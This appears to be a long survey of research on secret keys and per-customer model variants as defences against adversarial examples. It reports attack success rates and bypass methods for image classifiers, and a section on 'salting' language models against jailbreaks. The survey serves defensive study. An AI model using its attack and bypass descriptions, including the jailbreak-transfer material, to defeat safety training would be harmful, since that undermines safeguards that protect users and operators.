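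With 4 × 4 blocks, the three versions reached 92–93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 72% on ImageNet, compared with 95% and 74% for ordinary models. A standard gradient attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 succeeded every time against the ordinary models, but 2–5% of the time against the keyed CIFAR-10 models and 4–7% of the time against the keyed ImageNet models.

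AprilPyone and Kiya assumed an attacker who has stolen the trained weights and knows the algorithm but not the key. In that respect, the attacker is much stronger than the one in the 2018 experiments. But this attacker never sees the model's output with the correct key. Even the attacks labelled as black-box queried a copy of the model running with a guessed key. The experiments therefore don't cover an attacker who can query the deployed system, as a customer could.

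The bit-flipping results on CIFAR-10 show that the number of keys is a poor measure of protection. The block size determines the number of keys, because each key selects half of the values in a block.

| Block size | Possible keys | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 95.32% | 9.62% |
| 4 × 4 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 93.41% | 4.64% |
| 8 × 8 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁶ | 91.54% | 84.34% |
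| 16 × 16 | 4.5 × 10²²⁹ | 92.68% | 98.98% |

The version with the most keys was almost useless because attacks with a wrong key nearly always succeeded. The version with 924 keys resisted nine attacks in ten, but anyone with the weights could presumably try all 924 and keep the one that gave the best accuracy.

AprilPyone and Kiya also tested an attacker who searches for the key by trial and error. The attacker starts with a random key and repeatedly swaps two of its entries, keeping each swap that improves the stolen model's accuracy on a batch of 128 labelled images. This can work because a partly correct key partly restores accuracy. The search raised the attack success rate against 4 × 4 bit flipping from about 4% to 78%, but the rate stayed under 4% against pixel shuffling and FFX encryption.

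They cited Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for an acceptable secret and argued that their key met both, because the developer can replace it by retraining the model and nobody can extract it from the training data or the model. For bit flipping, their own search had already come close enough to the key to make the second claim doubtful.

### Different keys for different products

Another group, at Cambridge, wanted defences that needed little enough computation to run on small devices. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) trained networks to keep their *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, within chosen limits. An attack image often pushes some activation over a limit, which sets off an alarm. The choice of limits is the key. The group proposed that a manufacturer use different keys for the mass-market and industrial versions of a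 product, so that an attacker couldn't buy the cheaper version, develop attacks on it and use them against the industrial one.

Their experiments measured how well networks with three different keys detected attacks, but did not test that proposal by building an attack on one key and trying it on another. On MNIST, networks with each key detected at least 94% of images from a simple one-step attack, but only 1% to 12% of images from DeepFool, a stronger attack that refines an image over several steps. Shumailov and colleagues said that iterative attacks can break the defence and that they aimed to stop only low-effort attacks made on a large scale.

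Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) reported the transfer tests with a companion system, *Sitatapatra*, whose key is a polynomial and a threshold, for example the rule 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6. Training penalises any activation x that breaks the rule, so ordinary images rarely break it afterwards. An attack image built on a network with a different rule may break it and set off an alarm. A second component multiplies parts of each layer's output by constants that the developer generates using the key as a random seed, which makes networks with different keys differ more.

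The assumed attacker has complete access to one device and wants to attack another with the same architecture and training data but a different key. On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network called ResNet18, the results depended heavily on the attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the target's accuracy to 21%, only slightly above the 15% for networks without keys, but the detector flagged 95.5% of the images. Projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 61%, from 94% without an attack, and the detector flagged 0.3%. Shumailov and colleagues summarise their ResNet18 results as above 95% detection of all attack images, which fits the first attack but not the second. The keys' effect on accuracy in the absence of an attack is hard to judge, because the paper lists the same accuracies with and without keys, to the second decimal, for every network.

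They also found that the choice of keys matters. Attacks built on a network with the rule 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 transferred almost completely to one with the rule 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, though not the other way round. Activations in these networks are normally non-negative, so the two rules amount to upper limits of about 0.22 and 0.28. For rules of this kind, the effective key is a single number, and many polynomials give similar values, so there are fewer distinct keys than the number of polynomials suggests.

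Different keys can also help an investigator identify which device an attacker used. Shumailov and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict which of four keys an attack image came from. For images from a one-step attack, its predictions were right about 90% of the time for the two most distinctive keys, but only about half the time for the two similar ones.

They made modest claims about how many keys a manufacturer could use. A bank could have its own key for its cameras, and a mass-market manufacturer might divide its devices into several dozen families, as some makers of pay-television smartcards did. A separate key for every unit that sells for a few dollars would be impractical because each key requires another round of training, although running a keyed network took only 0.6–7.5% more computation. They also conceded that someone who can send inputs to a protected device and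 observe its outputs can still build attacks on it, and that the key only stops those attacks from spreading to other devices.

### Getting around the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the most damaging independent test in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*. They tested whether the attacker that AprilPyone and Kiya had assumed, who has the weights but not the key, could succeed without the key.

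Their attack keeps the stolen classifier's weights fixed and puts a new network, h, in the place of the secret transformation. The attacker trains h on ordinary labelled images until the stolen classifier labels them correctly. In symbols, with θ for the stolen weights and ψ for the weights of h, the attacker chooses ψ to minimise the average of

error( f_θ( h_ψ(x) ), y )

over training images x with correct labels y. The attacker can now calculate gradients through h and the classifier together, build attack images in the usual way, and use them on the real system. None of this involves querying the real system or learning the key.

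Against pixel shuffling, the attack reduced accuracy from 97% to 0%. Attacks transferred from other models had left it at 69% under one of the two limits on image changes that Rusu and colleagues used, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have kept trusting the defence. Taran and colleagues foresaw this kind of bypass in 2018 but thought an attacker would need to see the output of the secret step to train one. Access to the weights was enough, because a network trained on scrambled images contains a good deal of information about the scrambling.

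Rusu and colleagues then proposed their own keyed defence, LINAC. For each image, a small network learns to reproduce the colours from the pixel coordinates, always starting from the same secret random state, set by a 64-bit key. The classifier receives this network's internal activations instead of the image. With the right key, it was 93% accurate on CIFAR-10. Across 100,000 wrong keys, its accuracy averaged about 30% and reached 57% at best, whereas random guessing among the ten classes gives 10%.

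The defence did worse as Rusu and colleagues put more effort into attacking it. Attacks from ten substitute models, with keys chosen by the attacker, left accuracy at 76%. Attacks from 23 models of various kinds, taken together, reduced it to 37%, and the bypass attack reduced it to 35%. These accuracies are still much better than zero, but Rusu and colleagues were careful not to claim that the defence was robust. They also assumed that the attacker could not query the deployed model. Transforming an image for the defence takes about as much computation as running a large classifier on it.

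### Hiding the weights as well

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, who designed the pixel-shuffling defence, conceded in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) that well-designed adaptive attacks can bypass it. They also reported that, without stealing the model's weights, an attacker could train a substitute with a guessed key and transfer attacks from it, which cut the accuracy of the earlier keyed ImageNet model from 76% to 10%.

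The replacement defence starts from a public, pre-trained model and fine-tunes only its first layer and its final classification layer on scrambled images. Its accuracy without an attack was 72%, compared with 80% for the public model. Accuracy was 65% under attacks built on the public model and 71% under attacks built on a substitute model with a guessed key. In 2020 the attacker was assumed to have all the weights and lack only the key, but now the retrained layers were assumed to be secret too, which rules out the bypass attack. The defence had become a secret modification of a known base model, so the developer had to protect a set of trained weights rather than just a short key.

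A second paper of that year, *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), comes closest in this line of research to measuring the problem of a leaked base model. The researchers imagined a separate key for each phone or car. They took a public vision transformer, an image model that reads a picture in square patches, and fine-tuned it on images scrambled with a key. For some variants, they retrained all 87 million weights. For others, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition, here of 1.4 million weights. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of each variant. The attacks changed colour values by at most 4 out of 255.

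| Fine-tuning | Block size | No attack | Attack built on the public model | Attack built with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 × 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Full | 8 × 8 | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| Full | 16 × 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 × 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8 × 8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA | 16 × 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The public model was 85.10% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate under attack. Every variant resisted attacks well when the attacker had only the public model, but lost between two and five points of accuracy on ordinary images. The fully fine-tuned variants also resisted attackers who repeated the developer's procedure with their own key. These results are evidence that a secret modification can stop most attacks built on the base model if it changes the model enough.

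The LoRA variants show that testing a secret-key defence only with attacks from the public model can mislead. Under those attacks, LoRA appeared as safe as the more resource-intensive method, but once the attacker copied the method, the weakest LoRA variant classified fewer than one image in a hundred correctly. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the LoRA training did not fully adapt the first layer to the scrambling. If so, variants with different keys may all rely on features that the scrambling leaves unchanged, such as the average brightness of a block, and would then share the same weaknesses.

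Full fine-tuning took 15 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or 60 processor-hours per key, and LoRA took 20. A thousand fully fine-tuned variants would need 60,000 processor-hours. Sixty processor-hours is not much for replacing a single leaked variant of an image classifier, but Kerckhoffs had in mind a key that could be changed instantly.

### Querying the deployed model

None of the tests in the table let the attacker query the deployed variant. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) allowed such queries in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, which tested a similar keyed transformer on CIFAR-10. They used Square Attack, which changes random square regions of an image, queries the model, and keeps the changes that bring it closer to an error. The keyed model was 97.69% accurate without an attack, 93.78% accurate under a gradient attack by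 somebody without the key, and 0.43% accurate under Square Attack. The ordinary model was 0.85% accurate under Square Attack, so the key gave no protection against it.

An attacker can use the key without knowing it, because the system applies it to every image it receives, including the attacker's. The developer's remaining defense is to monitor queries, since this kind of attack needs many queries about slightly different versions of the same image.

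Iijima and colleagues tried to improve robustness by adding randomness. They trained four models, each with its own key, and for each query averaged the outputs of either three models chosen at random or all four. Accuracy under Square Attack was 76.5%, compared with 1.54% when they always averaged all four.

That improvement is probably fragile. If every choice of three models is equally likely, the average answer over many queries approaches the average of all four models. An attacker who sends each image several times and averages the answers is therefore attacking something very close to the fixed ensemble, which Square Attack had already defeated. This takes more queries, but Lucas and colleagues found that randomised defences are bad at resisting this sort of persistence. The standard Square Attack does no such averaging, so the 76.5% was measured against an attacker who had not adapted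 to the defence.

Using several keys helps when only some of them leak. *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023) reports that gradient attacks on a four-key ensemble failed when the attacker knew none of the keys or one. When the attacker knew all four, choosing models from the ensemble at random was no better than using all of them.

### Narrower claims since 2025

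Designers of more recent keyed systems tend to state these limits at the start. *SPRINT* (2025) uses a secret key to identify which generator produced an image. Its security claims hold only while the key stays secret and the attacker does not query the deployed detector, and it counts any attack optimised against the real keyed detector as a compromise of the secret. This leaves the operator responsible for preventing unrestricted queries to the detector.

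Defences that use a secret key are easily confused with defences that have none. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes a defence without a key, which uses a fixed, public rule to distort the data that attackers derive from a chip's power consumption and use to train classifiers. At the strongest setting, one attacking classifier was 45.5% accurate on distorted data, and retraining it on data distorted by the same rule raised its accuracy to 56.5%. The paper therefore classes the defence as obfuscation and suggests drawing a fresh secret pattern for each use.

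*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) studies a detector of attack images that relies on a fixed secret string of bits, and describes a better way to test a hidden key than guessing one and hoping the attack transfers. The attacker knows everything except the string, assigns a probability to each string the developer might have drawn, and designs the attack to account for all of them. The equivalent test for a secretly modified model would be to produce many variants using the developer's procedure and look for inputs that defeat as many of them as possible. Rusu and colleagues came closest to this when they combined attacks from ten substitute models with different keys, which did more damage than attacks from any single substitute.

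## Experiments with a different copy for each customer

When a company sells the same model to many customers, any of them can practise attacks on their own copy. Someone whose car recognises road signs can show it altered signs in their garage until one fools it, then put that sign beside a public road. If other cars run the same model, the sign will fool them too. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the seller give every buyer a slightly different copy, and tests ways of making many copies with little computation.

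Zhang and colleagues consider one buyer attacking another. The attacker can send any image to their own copy but sees only the label it returns. A search might take 10,000 probes, which is practical on the attacker's own car but not on a stranger's, so the attacker gets only one or a few tries at the victim's copy. The attacker may know how the seller makes the copies, but not the training data or the random seed behind each copy, which the researchers treat as the secret key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but they also assume that buyers can't read the weights of their own copies, because the seller either runs the models remotely or puts them in protected hardware.

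### Attractors and class bindings

The simplest way to make a second copy is to train the model again with a different random seed. The two models fail on partly different inputs, but each copy requires a full training run, and nobody can predict how different it will be. Other researchers have trained several copies together and penalised the weaknesses they share. This requires comparing every pair, and a thousand copies make almost 500,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues cite two such experiments, one that produced two copies and one that produced six.

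Their own main method leaves the original model M alone and adds a second function to it. For an image x, buyer k's copy outputs

M(x) + Aₖ(x),

rescaled so that the class scores add up to one. They call Aₖ an *attractor*, because it is meant to attract the attacker's search. In the simpler version, the buyer's seed generates a random pattern for each class, as large as the image. The more an image resembles a class's pattern, the more the attractor adds to the score for that class.

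Suppose an attacker wants the victim's copy to read a stop sign as a speed limit. The easiest way to raise the speed-limit score on the attacker's own copy is to mix a little of that copy's speed-limit pattern into the picture, so the attacker's search tends to find this change. The victim's copy has a different pattern. The images in these experiments have 3,072 numbers, and two random patterns of that length typically have a correlation of only about 0.02, so the change hardly affects the victim's scores.

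A second version replaces the resemblance to a pattern with a sawtooth function, which rises and falls repeatedly as the image changes and so has a steep slope near almost every image. This worked better than the simpler version, in which a small share of images still had nearly the same gradient in two copies. An attack on those images would probably work on both copies.

*Class binding* is the other way to rewrite a model without retraining it. The seed gives each class a partner, and an attacker trying to push an image out of one class has to use part of the change on that class's partner. Since the partners differ between copies, a change that is just large enough for one copy may be too small for another. Class bindings alone often did worse than retraining the model.

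### How often attacks carried over

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They ran three attacks that need only the model's output labels: the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA. The boundary attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image in small steps, keeping it misclassified. HopSkipJump and GeoDA use the labels of nearby images to work out which direction to move in.

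The carry-over rate is the share of images fooling the attacker's copy that also fool the victim's. For HopSkipJump on GTSRB, it was 6.5% between independently trained copies and 0.5% between copies with different attractors. If 1,000 cars passed a sign altered to fool the attacker's copy, it would fool an average of 65 cars at the first rate and five at the second.

A test on a single pair of copies can't show whether each altered sign fools a few cars or one altered sign in 200 fools every car. The second is a concern because every copy contains the same M.

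Attractors reduced accuracy only slightly in an early version of the paper, from 93.9% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.5% to 95.0% on GTSRB. Making another copy requires only a new seed, whereas each of MaungMaung and colleagues' fully fine-tuned variants took 60 processor-hours.

### Customers who pool their copies

Buyers who work together can average the outputs of their copies without seeing any weights. Each output contains the same M and a different attractor, so averaging preserves M and weakens the attractors. Random patterns fade at the same rate as random noise does when weights are averaged, so averaging 25 copies leaves about a fifth of the attractor.

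To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of DeepFool on the averaged output. DeepFool uses gradients, so the test assumes that the buyers have reverse-engineered approximate copies of their models. The success rate against another buyer's copy rose gradually with the number of pooled copies, and Zhang and colleagues judged the protection adequate for a reasonably large group. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, were less satisfied because the rise was roughly linear, so a large enough group would succeed every time.

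The researchers measured how much of the score change in successful CIFAR-10 attacks came from the original model and how much from the attractor. Usually one or the other accounted for nearly all of it. When the attacker had one copy, it was mostly the attractor, as intended, but the attractor's share was visibly smaller when the attacker had eight.

Their solution was to multiply the attractor by a weight α that depends on the image. The weight is high when the original model's two highest scores are close together, almost zero in the middle range, and high again when the model is very confident. As an attacker changes an image step by step, the attractor therefore changes too, and the search may loop without making progress. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, compared with 94.5% for fixed attractors and 96.3% for the original model.

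The table compares the two kinds of attractor when a single buyer attacks.

| Images | Attack | Fixed: success on own copy | Fixed: carry-over | Adaptive: success on own copy | Adaptive: carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 97.5% | 2.5% | 44.3% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | GeoDA | 94.8% | 9.2% | 25.6% | 4.3% |
| GTSRB | Boundary | 79.5% | 0.7% | 44.3% | 0.4% |
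| GTSRB | HopSkipJump | 96.4% | 0.5% | 40.2% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | GeoDA | 97.5% | 8.4% | 32.4% | 2.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from reducing the attacker's success on their own copy. For GeoDA on CIFAR-10, the chance that an attempt fools both copies, calculated by multiplying the two rates, falls from 8.7% to 1.1%. But the adaptive attractor mainly makes wrong answers harder to find, and none of the three attacks was designed to get around it.

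The DeepFool attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with forty pooled copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang also adapted the boundary attack so that an image had to fool every pooled copy. The adapted attack could handle only ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on GTSRB, and they could not tell whether its success rate was levelling off or still slowly rising.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that 15% is a real ceiling. One of their two simplified models of collusion gives each attack an effectiveness of

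ηO + (1 − η)Rᵢ

against copy i, where O is a random number shared by all copies, Rᵢ is a random number specific to copy i, and η sets the balance between them. The attack works if the total exceeds some threshold. In simulations with up to 17 pooled copies, the success rate against a new copy stayed below 20%, and they took this as a sign that a better defence could achieve the same. The formula itself has no such ceiling. An attack that beats a thousand copies almost certainly does so because O is very high, in which case it will almost certainly beat the next copy too. The plateau at 15% may simply be as far as a DeepFool search can get.

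### If a customer can read the weights

No published experiment appears to test whether someone who reads a copy's weights can find the attractor and remove it. The early version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues included attacks that use the copy's exact gradients, but these attacks targeted the whole copy with the attractor still in place. With a one-step gradient attack that changed each colour value by at most 3% of its range, 75% of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled one independently trained model also fooled another, compared with 26% for attractor copies. When the limit was 10%, the figures were 95% and 93%, so the attractors gave almost no advantage.

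The attractor looks easy to remove, because each copy is the sum of two separate parts and an attacker who can see both can delete the attractor. This leaves M, which every other buyer's copy also contains. In their second model of collusion, Zhang, Fang and Chang assume that an input that fools the original model fools every copy. An attacker who has stolen the base model already has M and doesn't need to delete anything.

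The adaptive version seems to be especially weak here, because of how it protects accuracy. When the original model is very confident, the weight is set to

α = (1 − ε) × (highest score − second-highest score) / (range of the attractor's outputs),

where ε is a very small number. This keeps the attractor just too weak to change the answer. It preserves the original model's correct answers, but it preserves confident mistakes equally well. An attacker who has M and finds an image that it misreads with great confidence therefore has an attack on every customer's copy, whatever the seeds are.

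*Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related design from the same group. It adds a small network called a tracer to each copy, mainly to identify which buyer's copy an attack came from. The original classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1. The tracer's scores lie between −1 and 1 and have a weight of at most 0.15 in the main tests, so a tracer can change the gap between two classes by at most 0.3. If the original classifier scores a wrong class more than 0.3 above the right one, every copy gets the image wrong.

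The tracers also all produce the same set of numbers and differ only in which number goes to which class. Fang and colleagues require that any two of these arrangements agree for at most one class. With ten classes, no two copies can assign the same numbers to both of the first two classes, so there can be at most 10 × 9 = 90 copies. Somebody who extracts one tracer could therefore prepare for all the others.

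In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023) also give customers different copies so that the first compromised copy can be traced. With five copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the method picked the right source more than 97% of the time. An attacker who deletes the tracer before building an attack would presumably delete the evidence too, but tracing can still discourage attackers who have only black-box access.

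A seller could make removal harder by training a single network to imitate the combined output, so that the weights are no longer in two separate parts. Each copy would then need its own training run, which attractors were meant to avoid.

The closest experiment to one in which customers can read their own weights comes from *federated learning*, where many participants train a model together without sharing their data. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 participants. Each participant used its own model's weights to build attack images, which were then tried on the other participants' models. In personalised training, participants learn from each other but end up with different models.

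| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on another participant's attack images |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% | 0% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% |
| Separate models, no cooperation | 38% | 33% |
| One shared model, trained on attack images | 80% | 30% |
| Personalised models, trained on attack images | 66% | 48% |

The differences between personalised models gave little protection on their own once the attacker could compute gradients. They helped much more when the models had also been trained on attack images, but accuracy on ordinary images then fell to 66%. Pooling the models of three participants made attacks on the plain personalised models more successful, but the models trained on attack images still resisted them. Kim and colleagues allowed fairly large changes to the images, and their models differ because the participants' data differ, so the figures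 don't transfer directly to secret modifications. The results suggest that variety between copies works better as an addition to a robust model than as a substitute for one.

### Salted language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often an attack built on one customer's variant of a language model works on another customer's. The closest proposal is "LLM salting", which Vörös developed at the security company Sophos and described in *Locking it down* (2025). It is meant to defend against *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Many companies build on the same few models, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and use it against all of them.

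The name "salting" comes from password storage. A system adds a different random value, the salt, to each password before scrambling it, so that attackers can't compute one table of scrambled passwords and use it on everybody. Even if the salt isn't secret, attackers have to start again for each user. Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025) claims that salting models would likewise force attackers to recompute their jailbreaks for every salted copy.

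Salting relies on the finding that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. Vörös estimated this direction by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Further fine-tuning rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests while keeping its activations away from that direction. The test used 300 jailbreaks each for Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, all of which had worked on the original models. After salting, 2.75% worked on Llama and 1.35% on Vicuna, with no measurable loss on a test of general knowledge. When ordinary fine-tuning or a change to the model's standing instructions was used instead, about 40–60% still worked on Llama.

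These are strong results against an attacker who has only the base model and doesn't know about the salting, but they don't show that two salted copies differ. A password salt is drawn at random for each user, whereas this training objective moves every copy away from the same direction, and only the ordinary randomness of training varies between customers. An attacker could salt their own copy of the base model and develop jailbreaks against it, but nobody has published a test of this attack.

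Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, tested attackers who can read the modified weights, but made only one defended version of each model rather than one per customer. Their fine-tuning pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests away from that of a second model, the anchor. Of 2,000 jailbreaks built on 20 models, at most 1.1% worked on any of the five defended models. Before the defence, 36% had worked on Mistral 7B.

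They then ran five kinds of attack directly on the defended weights. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model. An attack that changes the numbers representing a prompt inside the model, instead of the prompt's words, still succeeded 40–88% of the time on the two largest models. A customer who can only send text can't use that attack on somebody else's copy. An attack that rephrases requests in ordinary language needs only text, and it still worked 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% without the defence.

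Training took 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so a thousand copies would need 250 to 500 processor-hours. A seller could in principle use one customer's copy as the anchor for the next. But Wertheizer and colleagues got their best results with anchors from a different family of models. Anchors from the same family had a weaker effect, and all copies of a single base model belong to the same family.

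## Experiments on replacing a model after its weights leak

A developer can also use its variants one at a time and bring in a new one whenever attackers steal the one in service. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) built a system called Neo to do this, described in *Post-breach Recovery*. They expect the weights to leak, probably more than once, and ask how many leaks a service can survive. Their main worry is that new training data is hard to collect. One public collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions took 20 years to gather, so a hospital whose skin lesion classifier is stolen can't simply collect new images and train a replacement.

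They measure success by the *number of breaches recoverable*, which is how many versions can leak before attacks built on all of them together succeed more than 20% of the time against the next version. They chose this threshold because classifiers for some of their tasks already misclassify about 20% of ordinary images, and because an attacker limited to that success rate would need at least five tries on average.

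Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method and has the weights of every leaked version, plus 10% of the original training data. The attacker doesn't have the weights of the version in service and can query that version only a limited number of times. Shan and colleagues leave attacks that rely on many queries, such as the Square Attack that defeated the keyed transformers, to other defences. They also assume that the developer notices each leak.

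### Making each version different

Neo trains every version from scratch on the same task images, mixed with some irrelevant ones under false labels. One version of a classifier for animals and vehicles might learn that stop signs count as cats, and the next that speed-limit signs do. Each class gets its own set of irrelevant images, called its *hidden distribution*. Training minimises

(error on the task images) + λ × (error on the hidden images, given their false labels),

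where λ sets how much the hidden images count. Their only purpose is to bend the model's behaviour in places where ordinary images don't occur. Two versions should therefore agree on ordinary images and differ elsewhere, including where attack images lie.

The hidden images come from a generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture of a face. Similar lists produce similar faces, so to get a set of similar faces, the developer picks a random list and feeds the generator others close to it. An extra training term pushes the model to represent hidden images and task images in similar ways. Without it, the model might process the two separately, and an attacker could target only the part that handles the task.

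These differences alone would have given little protection to a developer that swapped versions. Attack images fooled the leaked version they were built on 97.2% of the time, and still fooled the next version 86.6% of the time.

### Why a successful attack still shows

An attacker with a leaked version of the model tunes an image to make that version as confident as possible in the wrong class. The next version may make the same mistake, but usually with less confidence, because the attacker could not tune the image to it. Neo's filter checks for this drop in confidence.

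Let F₁ to Fᵢ be the leaked versions and Fᵢ₊₁ the one in service. For an image x, let y be the class that Fᵢ₊₁ chooses. The loss ℓ(F(x), y) is −ln of the probability that version F gives to y, so a confident version has a loss near zero. The filter calculates

Δ(x) = the largest value, over j = 1, …, i, of ℓ(Fᵢ₊₁(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y)

and rejects the image if Δ(x) reaches a threshold T.

Suppose one version has leaked, the threshold T is 0.3, and an attacker has altered a stop sign so that the leaked version gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.999, for a loss of 0.001. The new version also classifies the sign as "speed limit", but with a probability of 0.45, for a loss of 0.799. The difference Δ is 0.798, so the filter rejects the image. For a photograph of a real speed-limit sign, the leaked version might give a probability of 0.96 and the new one 0.94. The losses are then 0.041 and 0.062,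 and the difference of 0.021 is far below the threshold. If the new version classifies the altered sign correctly, y is "stop sign", to which the leaked version gives a very low probability. Δ is then negative and the filter lets the image through, which does no harm.

To get a false-positive rate of 5%, the developer runs ordinary images through the filter and sets T at the value that 95% of their scores fall below.

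Shan and colleagues support the filter with a proof for a simplified case. Near the attack image, the leaked version's loss is u², where u is how far the image is from the attacker's ideal, and the new version's loss is (u − D)², where D is the shift between the versions. If the attacker has brought the loss on the leaked version down to at most γ, the loss on the new version is higher by

(u − D)² − u² = D² − 2uD ≥ D(D − 2√γ).

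With γ = 0.01 and D = 0.5, the increase is at least 0.15. If D is smaller than 2√γ, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any increase. A more thorough attacker reaches a smaller γ, which makes the increase easier to detect. This fits the surprising experimental result that Neo did better against stronger attacks. However, the proof assumes that the versions differ by a simple shift, which may not be true of real networks.

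### How many leaks Neo survived

The tests covered CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a set of skin-cancer images in seven classes, and a face-recognition task with 1,283 people. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) and a variant of CW called EAD. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on every task at a 5% false-positive rate, and at least 98.9% at a 1% rate. The table gives the average number of leaks survived at the 5% rate.

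| Task | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, Neo's versions | Leaks survived, PGD | Leaks survived, CW | Leaks survived, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin cancer | 83.3% | 82.9% | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | 99.5% | 99.3% | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 77.9% | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, not counting the filter, which has a much larger effect because it wrongly rejects one ordinary image in twenty. With no false positives, Neo withstood only about four leaks against PGD.

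Each leak makes attacks harder to filter, because an attacker can search for an image that fools all the leaked versions at once and so is less closely tuned to any one of them. On CIFAR-10, Δ for PGD attacks fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven. After one leak, the leaked version gave the wrong class roughly five times the probability that the new version did, but after seven it gave less than twice the probability. The filter caught 81% of attacks after seven leaks. Independent random cryptographic keys don't have this weakness, because seven leaked keys don't help an attacker find the eighth.

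The filter also has to run every leaked version on every input. After seven leaks, the time per image rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 13 to 91 on ImageNet. Several processors can share the work, but the total computation still grows with each leak. Keeping the old versions on the server is also risky, because a new attacker who breaks in after seven leaks gets all eight versions.

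Shan and colleagues compared Neo with earlier methods for training sets of models that fail on different inputs, sometimes called *disjoint ensembles*. One method, TRS, penalises models for having similar gradients. Another trains each model on attacks built using the others, and they also tried this one with varied architectures and training algorithms. They also tested a trapdoor defence, which plants a different weakness in each version so that attacks on a leaked version carry a recognisable signature. With one version deployed at a time, these methods survived 0.1 to 1.8 leaks on average.

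The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Neo's versions, because the disjoint models did not have Neo's filter. The filter needs versions that differ, and disjoint models also differ, so it might have helped them too. Most of Neo's protection after one leak clearly came from the filter, since changing the version alone had stopped so few attacks. Neo's secret version mostly serves to provide a second classification of the image, from a model the attacker couldn't access while preparing it.

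### Attackers who make their own versions

Shan and colleagues tried seven adaptive attacks. Some tune the image less closely to the leaked versions, for example by resizing it or blanking out random pixels during the search. These reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by at most one. In another, the attacker uses queries to estimate T, then moves the image away from the point where its loss on the leaked versions is lowest until that loss has risen by the estimated amount. Fewer than 36% of the resulting images fooled the new version, and 37% of those got past the filter, so at most about 13% did both.

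The other attackers imitate the developer by making their own versions of the model. The simplest attack sets a randomly chosen share of a leaked version's weights to zero and retrains it on the attacker's 10% of the data. Removing 30% of the weights reduced the number of leaks Neo survived to about 5.5. Removing more helped Neo, because the attacker's model became too different for its attacks to transfer. Training a new model to imitate the leaked ones reduced the number of leaks survived by at most 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and faces. On skin cancer and ImageNet, fewer than 2% of the resulting attacks transferred.

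In the most ambitious attack, the attacker tries to make a leaked version forget all the generator's faces, then trains it on new hidden images using Neo's method. Against PGD, the number of leaks survived fell from 7.1 to 5.4 on CIFAR-10, from 7.9 to 6.4 on faces and from 7.5 to 6.2 on ImageNet. On skin cancer, the number rose by 0.8, probably because forgetting damaged the model too much.

All these attackers lacked 90% of the training data. Neo assumes that the developer moves the training data and the hidden images to a secure offline machine. None of the seven attacks tested an attacker with the full training set, who could repeat the developer's procedure from scratch as often as they liked. This is the obvious next test, because the LoRA variants of the keyed image classifiers looked safe until the attacker repeated the developer's procedure.

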